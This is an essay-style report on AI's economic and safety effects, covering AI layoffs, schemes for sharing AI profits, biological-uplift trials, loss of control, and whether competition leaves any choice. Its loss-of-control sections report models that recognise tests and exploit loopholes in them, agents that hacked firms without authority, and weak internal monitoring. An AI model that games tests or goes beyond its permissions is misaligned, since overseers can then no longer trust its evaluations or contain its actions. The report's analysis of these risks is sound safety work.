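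The arrival of robots made workers about four percentage points more likely to remain in their plant if it had a works council, but had no such effect in plants without one. Older workers benefited most, since they found it hardest to get another job. The councils made a difference only where employers could easily find replacements, because employers kept their workers anyway where labour was scarce.

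The councils also seem to have influenced which technology plants adopted. Plants with councils bought higher-quality robots, trained more of their workers and had faster productivity growth afterwards. One possible reason is that an employer who can't easily dismiss people has little reason to buy a robot that only just pays for itself. The study matched workers by plant size, industry and whether the plant had a council, but it couldn't assign councils at random. Well-managed firms might both have councils and get more out of their robots, much as American-owned firms in Britain got more out of their computers.

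### AI and jobs in late 2026

The evidence on AI and employment is much cruder than the evidence on robots. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count misses companies that stop hiring or leave jobs unfilled, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI. Goldman's model of the net effect estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

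Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman found in August that AI's effects on jobs were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, a Goldman memo also described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

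Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the figure is an estimate relative to a trend and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The jobs also go to different people, so a graphic designer who loses her job gains nothing from a shortage of electricians in Louisiana.

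Both younger and older workers show signs of harm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that unemployment is higher among young technology workers than in the technology workforce as a whole, and that among people who have already lost a job to AI, those aged 35 and over are suffering most. Protection against dismissal might help the older group but do nothing for graduates who have not yet found a job.

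Call centres are a clearer case of decline. Worldwide employment in them is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row. Before that, it had not done so in any quarter since 2009. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move to better-paid work in fields such as technical support and software. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

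The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That industry includes much more than call centres, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict. AI may also help some countries win work from others. Research cited by Fortune (2026) found that an early AI translation feature on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that something similar may now be happening with labour, because language is less of a barrier to hiring abroad.

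None of these figures can show whether policy made a difference, because they record what happened under existing rules and don't compare places where AI was equally useful but the rules differed. Researchers could repeat the works council study with German offices that adopt AI. The job counts also don't measure who received the money that employers saved, which might have gone to shareholders, customers or the remaining staff.

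### How a tax could leave workers better off

In this invented example, an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital receive 40. AI raises output to 130, but labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, so workers' income drops to 52 and owners' income rises to 78. A 15% tax on the owners' income raises 11.7. If the government pays all of it to workers, they have 63.7 and the owners have 66.3, so both groups are better off than before AI.

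A tax of just over 10% would be enough to bring workers back to 60, but restoring their original *share* of output would require a tax of one third.

The example assumes that the tax doesn't reduce output, but owners might invest less or move their money abroad. With the 15% tax, workers receive 49% of output from wages and payments combined, so they are better off than before AI as long as output stays above about 122. Output would fall to that level if the tax wiped out a quarter of the growth from AI.

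Totals also don't show how individuals fare. If 100 workers used to earn 0.6 each, an equal payment gives each of them 0.117, about a fifth of the old wage. That is a welcome addition for workers who still have jobs, but far too little to replace a lost wage.

Suppose the government had instead encouraged tools that assist workers. Output rises only to 120, but labour keeps its 60% share.

| | Output | Workers | Owners |
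|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Automation, no tax | 130 | 52 | 78 |
| Automation, 15% tax | 130 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| Automation, tax of about 26% | 130 | 72 | 58 |
| Assisting tools, no tax | 120 | 72 | 48 |

Workers get 72 with the assisting tools, which is more than they get with automation and a 15% tax. But if the government raises the tax to about 26%, automation also gives workers 72, and owners get 10 more than they would with the assisting tools. On these numbers, anyone who trusts the government to collect the tax and pay it out every year should prefer automation, unless they value work for reasons other than pay. The case for steering technology toward assisting tools therefore depends heavily on whether the government can be trusted to do this.

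### Four ways to share the proceeds

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies voluntarily promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose a company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion today. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe 20% of the $800 billion above that threshold, or $160 billion. Signing costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, and the money can go to people in any country.

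It is hard to hold a company to its promise once it is that rich. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. It abandoned the limit when it restructured in 2025, although its non-profit foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company.

Governments can tax capital without companies' consent. They can tax profits, dividends or gains in the value of shares, and use the money to pay benefits or cut taxes on wages. Companies respond by moving profits to countries with low taxes. To limit this, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, but the United States later won an exemption for its own. A tax specifically on robots or AI would also discourage automation, but unlike a general tax on profits, it would require officials to decide which technologies count. Word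 processors, for example, would have qualified because they replaced typists.

With a public wealth fund, the government owns shares on behalf of its citizens and receives part of the profits. In the example, a fund that owned 15% of all capital would receive 11.7 a year, as much as the tax raises. That is a very large holding, since Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares after three decades of saving oil revenue. A government also has to buy before AI profits push share prices up, or it will pay for most of the gains in advance. A fund's main advantage is that it can own shares in foreign companies, so a country with no AI industry can still receive some of the income.

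Governments can also share access to computing power, as some already do with researchers and small firms that can't afford their own. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or give away. This would help people with an idea for a business, but most people would probably sell their share, which would make it similar to a cash payment. It would need to be a share of total capacity, because a fixed amount would soon be worth very little if computing keeps halving in price about every two years.

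### Will people keep the power to demand a share?

All four methods depend on a company keeping a promise or a government maintaining a policy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives them a reason to look after their citizens. That reason weakens if AI does the work and provides the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence without any single dramatic advance in AI, and that preventing this would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much more research.

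In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare reliance on AI revenue with the "resource curse" of some oil-rich countries. A ruler who lives on oil revenue can neglect schools and ignore the public, because his income doesn't depend on either. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that live on AI revenue to have the same incentives.

There would be enough money to share. If output in the invented economy grew to 300 and labour's share fell to 5%, workers would earn 15 and owners 285. A tax of about 16% on owners' income would bring workers back to 60, and that rate is only slightly higher than in the original example. The tax would cost owners little, but they might no longer have to agree to it.

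Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, but they receive large payments, largely because they vote. However, they live in countries that still depend on workers, who hope to receive pensions themselves. Rich Gulf monarchies provide generously for their citizens out of oil revenue, without needing much of their labour or giving them much say in government. But they exclude foreign workers, who make up most of the population in several of these countries, from these benefits. So people without bargaining power can be well off, but only if those in charge choose to include them.

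Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund every year since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Voters have kept the dividend, but they haven't been able to protect its size. Norway did better at saving its oil money for the public, and it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil.

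The German works councils are somewhat encouraging, because their legal rights most helped workers whom employers could easily replace. A legal right can therefore make up for weak bargaining power in the labour market. But workers obtained that right when their labour was needed, and it works only while employers obey the courts.

Workers still have most of the bargaining power they are ever likely to have, because only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026. They could use that power now to obtain shares in their own names or a fund with constitutional protection. Either would be harder to take away than a benefit that politicians set every year, although no form of ownership is safe from a government that has stopped obeying its own laws.

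Some people are already in the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A call-centre worker in Manila can't vote for a tax on an American AI company, and she can't strike against it, because it doesn't employ her. A wealth fund that buys foreign shares is one of the few remedies her government could adopt without American consent.

The possible loss of bargaining power also strengthens the case for tools that assist workers. In the invented economy, automation with a high enough tax was better for everyone, but only if the tax lasted. Tools that assist workers produce less, but employers still need people, who can defend their share by striking as well as voting. If full automation is inevitable, as the start-up Mechanize has argued, such tools would only give people time to secure ownership and legal rights.

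## Are there dangers that no control on access or use could contain?

Most of the arrangements described so far can do a lot of good without working perfectly. If identity checks stop 99 out of 100 hackers, hospitals suffer far fewer break-ins. A tax that some companies avoid still pays for benefits. An imperfect control is much less reassuring when a single failure could kill millions of people. A rule about which customers may use a model also does nothing if the model causes harm inside the company that built it.

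### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have kept his idea secret, but other physicists would have had it too. The US government could have banned nuclear physics research at home but not abroad, and nobody could have removed every battery and pane of glass from the economy. Bostrom expects that people would have destroyed many cities, whether out of hatred, for money or just to see what would happen.

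Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mix of benefit and harm). A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it, and his hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

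The words "by default" refer to what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly how the world works now. In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. The hypothesis predicts devastation only if this condition lasts, so it doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed or assume that a capability always has the same effects. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

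He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Why devastation becomes likely | Bostrom's example | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive force | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | A way to make states keep the peace |
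| 2b | Very many people gain by each doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Rules that bind nearly every country |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

Restricting access to an AI model mainly addresses Type 1, and a moderate restriction may not help much. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a new technology would need to devastate civilisation. For example, the answer might be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then span less than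 a third of one of the six ranges, lowering the chance of devastation by about five percentage points. Dividing the number by 1,000 would span three ranges and lower the chance by 50 points. The same arithmetic applies to a rule that keeps such people away from a dangerous model.

Bostrom's general remedy for Type 1 is surveillance. He imagines a world in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, software monitors their hands, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he leaves for others to weigh. They are severe, since a government able to stop any small group from building a weapon could also stop it from organising an opposition party. He also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks on the staff of some laboratories.

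No invention has yet devastated the civilisation that made it, which Bostrom attributes to luck. But most people would survive a disaster that killed 15% of the world's population, his threshold for devastation, and they would remember it. The lack of such a disaster is therefore some evidence that these inventions, which he calls "black balls", are rare. It is weaker evidence about a field where people have only just gained new abilities.

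### When both sides invest more

Bostrom's bombs favour attackers because he designed the example that way. With real technologies, the offence–defence balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same effort) can change as both sides put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that such increases often help attackers at first and defenders later.

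Their model of software flaws shows why. A program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and a defender finds *D*, each at random. The number that the attacker can expect to know about and the defender to have missed is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives the following results.

| Flaws that each side finds | Expected flaws that only the attacker knows |
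|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first the attacker and the defender rarely find the same flaws, so each improvement in finding flaws gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of them, few remain that only the attacker could know. But if there are ten flaws, a defender who has found nine is no safer against an equally thorough attacker than when each had found one, so almost all of the benefit comes from finding the last few.

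Extending a defensive wall can make it disproportionately more useful, because attackers can go around a partial one. The Maginot Line protected only part of France's border, and in 1940 the German army went around it. A line twice as long might have been far more than twice as useful.

The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. Neither is true of real software, and maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Attackers could therefore benefit from better AI models for a long time before the advantage shifts to defenders. The model also assumes that the two sides search independently, so defenders would do better than it predicts if different AI models tend to find the same flaws. Giving defenders a better AI model first also helps them. If they find eight flaws while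 attackers still find two, attackers can expect to find only 0.4 flaws that defenders missed, compared with 1.6 if both sides find two.

In some conflicts, the balance may never shift toward the defender. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, two missiles get through if the enemy fires ten, and 20 get through if it fires 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could fire enough interceptors to form an unbroken wall, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

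Real cyber conflict is also more varied than the model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyberattackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each one. For example, attackers need to succeed only once, but defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

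Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but in their model defenders win in the end if they can cover every route of attack. A vaccine against one disease covers one route, and an attacker may choose another. Protective equipment and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases at once, so they come closer to covering every route. The balance between attack and defence in biology may therefore depend partly on which defences governments pay for.

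### Novices in the laboratory

A Type 1 vulnerability seems most plausible in biology, because a disease can spread by itself. Bostrom compares two cases in which a semi-skilled team of five would need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

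AI models already do very well on written tests of biology. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Models also help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

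Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, four hours a day, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

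| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance, and the difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. But participants with AI got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

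This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists. The trial was preregistered, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both the novices and the models.

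### Why did the models help so little?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. If this explanation is right, better models might not help novices much more.

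Another explanation is that the models often gave incorrect advice, which novices seldom know enough to notice. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND found these errors when they studied the messages between participants and models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The 2026 models they tested give more accurate advice. So part of the public's protection in 2025 came from a weakness in the models that developers have since reduced.

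Even if a model's advice becomes more accurate, a novice may not be able to follow it. Testing this would take another laboratory trial, and the more recent evidence is less direct. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and experts assessed the plans. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

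Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to find out how much danger the release would add to what people could already get. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it is flawed as a general policy. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release can pass by adding only a little help, while the total help available to a novice keeps growing.

Experts may also be a better group to study than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, points out that people trained in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They already have practical skills and can spot a bad answer. A trial of beginners could find almost no effect even if AI made a real difference to people with some training.

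### The barriers that remain

Someone with good answers from an AI model would still face several barriers to causing disease. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Even the few participants who completed the core tasks had therefore not shown that they could make a weapon.

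| Barrier | How AI could lower it | Who can keep it high |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | By giving better advice | Developers, until someone publishes an equally good model |
| Hands-on skill | By coaching people or by running laboratory robots | Operators of automated laboratories |
| Equipment | Only slightly, unless customers can use a laboratory remotely | Laboratories that check their staff and customers |
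| Materials, including synthetic DNA | Only slightly, if suppliers check their orders | Suppliers and regulators |

Hands-on skill may be the barrier that changes fastest. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on it because they think the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The novices learned some of these skills in eight weeks, and more than half of those without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard.

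Robots can also replace some of the skill that laboratory work requires. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an AI model that wrote instructions for joining pieces of DNA and successfully carried them out on a laboratory robot. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents plan experiments from an ordinary written request and run the equipment. But Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built that laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed its breakdowns, and that it did not work with living cells. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which existing tests of AI may not capture.

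Unlike controls on models, controls on materials work whichever model an attacker has used. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, so that nobody could buy a machine to make it at home. A control like this can work for biology because the materials are fairly specialised, but it would have been useless against bombs made from glass and batteries.

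When AI lowers one barrier to an attack, the other barriers can still keep the chance of success low. Suppose an attacker has to overcome four barriers and has a 20% chance with each. The chance of overcoming all four is 0.16%. If AI raises the chance for one barrier to 80%, the total quadruples but is still only 0.64%.

Now suppose that 100 groups try. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 15% to 47%. With break-ins at hospitals, the harm depends on the number of successes, and one more does limited damage. With a disease that spreads from person to person, one success could be enough for a catastrophe, even if the other 99 groups failed. The calculation also treats the barriers as independent, although someone who already works in a virology laboratory may have overcome most of them.

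Forecasters expect AI to increase the overall risk by less than it increases novices' success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The risk would double if a quarter of it now came from people whose chances rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same. Doubling the risk of a pandemic would still be very serious.

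Developers have had to make decisions without settled evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release. The laboratory trial later suggested that the models of that summer gave only modest help. The safeguards were still defensible, because they inconvenience legitimate users relatively little and a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can relax them later.

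### When the AI system itself does the harm

Checks on customers address dangers that come from the person using the model. In a loss of control, an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked for, and people struggle to stop it. Vetting customers offers no protection against that, because it can happen even when the customer is honest.

People disagree about what counts as loss of control. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* used the term for situations with no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes cases where people regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict"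 loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that none of these dangers requires a machine that hates people. They also argue that each step from a local failure to a global catastrophe needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI system disobeyed an instruction, for example, does not show that it could cause a disaster, let alone one nobody could recover from.

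Stix and colleagues concentrate on what people allow a system to do, because researchers still understand little about which capabilities or tendencies lead to loss of control. They recommend that organisations check:

- the deployment context, and in particular whether it is a high-stakes one such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research
- the system's affordances, such as access to email
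- its permissions, meaning what it has authority to do with those affordances

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to arrange appointments. The agent needs to read the calendar and message patients, but it doesn't need to change prescriptions, so the hospital should not connect it to the pharmacy. It also needs patients' contact details, but the hospital can let it read them without letting it delete them. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. If the agent malfunctions, patients may miss appointments, but they won't be given the wrong drug.

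These limits are inexpensive, and organisations can apply them today without knowing why a system might misbehave. One weakness is the constant pressure to loosen them, because employers want agents that can do more without asking. Stix and colleagues warn that a very advanced system might also persuade poorly informed users to give it more access than it needs. The other weakness is that a capable agent may get around a limit. The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms had no authority to do so.

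Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. They think society is very likely to face such a threat at some point.

The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of the probability of any particular scenario. It relies heavily on long time spans, because an event with a steady yearly risk becomes likely if the risk lasts long enough. A risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance over a century. But a risk of 0.1% a year gives less than 10%, so permissions, monitoring and emergency plans could greatly reduce the danger without eliminating it.

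### Low risk because of limited ability

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, is the best recent evidence on how well a developer controls its models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

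METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is an outside judgement about one company at one time, and METR could be mistaken in either direction. If it is right, the risk was low largely because the models had limited capabilities, and that protection will weaken as models improve. Safeguards can keep working against more capable models, up to a point. Anthropic has released more capable models since July, so it would need new evidence that the risk is still low, and that evidence would have to depend more on its safeguards.

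Such evidence is getting harder to produce. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so good test results have become less reassuring.

### Models that nobody outside the company can use

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back.

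Anthropic's point follows from how companies use their models. A developer's own staff may give a model access to source code, large amounts of computing power and the training of its successor. Stix and colleagues would count AI research among the high-stakes contexts. An unreleased model can therefore have more powerful affordances than the public version would, with fewer outsiders to notice a problem. Thieves can also steal its weights.

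Keeping a model internal still prevents a good deal of harm, though how much depends on the danger. It keeps the model away from criminals and limits the number of places where something could go wrong.

| Danger | What withholding a model does | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use it to attack computers | Delays them until a similar model becomes available | Repairs to software during the delay |
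| Someone uses it to help make a biological weapon | Delays the help, which matters more because one success could be enough | Checks on DNA orders and laboratories, and preparation for pandemics |
| It causes harm while working for a customer | Prevents it | Limited permissions and monitoring, if the developer releases it later |
| It causes harm while working for its developer | Nothing | Limited permissions and monitoring inside the company, or a decision not to train or run it |

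For the danger in the last row, the important decision comes before release, when a company first lets its own staff and agents use a new model. Some companies already account for this in their policies, as OpenAI does with its rule on safeguards during the development of "Critical" models. Governments have been slower. The American framework's 30-day review ends when other trusted partners get the model, so if a developer never shares a model, there is no date to set when the review should start. In Europe, the AI Act's disputed research exemption may also leave out internal models. To close this gap, governments could require developers to report when they start using a model internally, and to show an independent evaluator what the model can access and who is monitoring it.

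## Does competition leave any real choice?

A company that monitors its models closely, or delays a release while hospitals repair their systems, is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. The strongest determinist argument about AI starts from this disadvantage. A determinist can accept that access, release order, deployment context and distribution all change a capability's effects, but argue that competition between companies and between countries determines all four, so nobody can arrange them differently for long.

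### Japan's two centuries without guns

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed a version of this argument as an academic and called it military–economic adaptationism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled an old objection to determinism, that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to go through it. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition forces people through the door.

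The process resembles natural selection. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology at first. But if one group uses it to become richer or better armed, the others have to copy that group or risk losing land, customers or independence. Eventually most surviving societies have adopted the technology, whether or not anybody wanted that result. Wars and bankruptcies can be rare, because leaders who foresee defeat will adopt the technology early. Dafoe compares these leaders to engineers who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for an aeroplane to crash.

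Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. By Dafoe's account, they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Within 15 years, reformers had overthrown the shogunate, and Japan then set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan did have a choice, but only while the West left the country alone.

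Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns. Even if Dafoe is right, the choice lasted more than 200 years, which is far longer than most policies need to last. Japan had that time because it was an island and nobody strong enough to threaten it took much interest in it. A country that declines to use AI may have much less time, since its rivals can sell software across an ocean in seconds.

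### Choice looks smaller from a distance

Dafoe also observes that scholars who study one invention in detail usually find people making decisions, while those who study whole centuries usually find something closer to determinism. He thinks each group can be right about what it studies. Similarly, wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on a sea while the Moon explains the tides, and a scientist who measured only ripples might wrongly conclude that the Moon has no effect on the sea.

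His examples of tides include the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip and the recovery of Germany and Japan after the Second World War. He says both economies returned to roughly their pre-war paths within about a decade. But the war had killed tens of millions of people. A long-run pattern can therefore hold while governments' decisions still matter enormously to those alive at the time. Most of the harms and benefits people now expect from AI would arrive within years or decades, the timescale on which decisions make the most difference. And if a disaster destroyed civilisation, the long-run trend might never resume.

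Given this theory, Dafoe wants people to look for changes that will last and avoid wasting effort where rivals will cancel it out, rather than give up. He also accepts that military competition has declined, which should leave countries freer than they were for most of history, although warnings about falling behind an adversary are still powerful in politics.

### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can build barriers that slow the water, but it will still reach the valley floor. The three work at Mechanize, the start-up that wants to automate all work, and they argue in five steps:

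1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and people usually make it soon after it becomes possible. For example, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
2. Most problems have few efficient solutions, so separate societies converge on the same ones. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities built on grids, after more than 10,000 years apart.
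3. People can easily restrict a technology if it has a good substitute. A country can replace nuclear power with coal or gas, but nothing replaces nuclear weapons.
4. Efforts to prevent a technology will therefore fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
5. AI that replaces workers offers such an advantage. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

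Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. They argue that people should hasten it because it will bring abundance and medical cures. Their argument depends on these benefits, because people have no reason to hasten something bad just because it is inevitable. But Barnett and colleagues give the benefits only a few sentences, and say almost nothing about who would receive the abundance.

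The essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Mechanize benefits if engineers believe that refusing to work on automation would change nothing. That is a good reason to check the essay's examples, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, just not to forgo it entirely. Someone could accept all five steps and still want hospitals to get a new model six months before criminals do, or want workers to own shares in the companies that replace them. Barnett and colleagues mainly argue that automation will arrive. To show that its effects are fixed too, they would have to show that competition determines the rules, safeguards and taxes around it.

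### The argument in symbols

Let *G* stand for all four governance levers together. Realised impact then depends on the capability and on governance:

*I* = *f*(*C*, *G*).

Now suppose that each level of capability has one most competitive set of arrangements, *g*(*C*), and that any company or country with different ones loses to its rivals until it changes or disappears. Then *G* = *g*(*C*), and

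*I* = *f*(*C*, *g*(*C*)) = *h*(*C*).

Impact now depends on capability alone, as it did under the fixed mapping from capability to impact, but we can now reach this conclusion without assuming that governance settings make no difference.

In the Turkish tutoring experiment, two tutors used the same model, but pupils did worse in the exam with one than with the other, so *f* depends on *G*. But the researchers decided which class got which tutor. Outside an experiment, pupils may prefer the tutor that gives them the answer, and companies that compete for pupils may all end up selling that one. Better arrangements would then exist, but nobody would use them. The evidence that settings matter therefore can't refute the competition argument.

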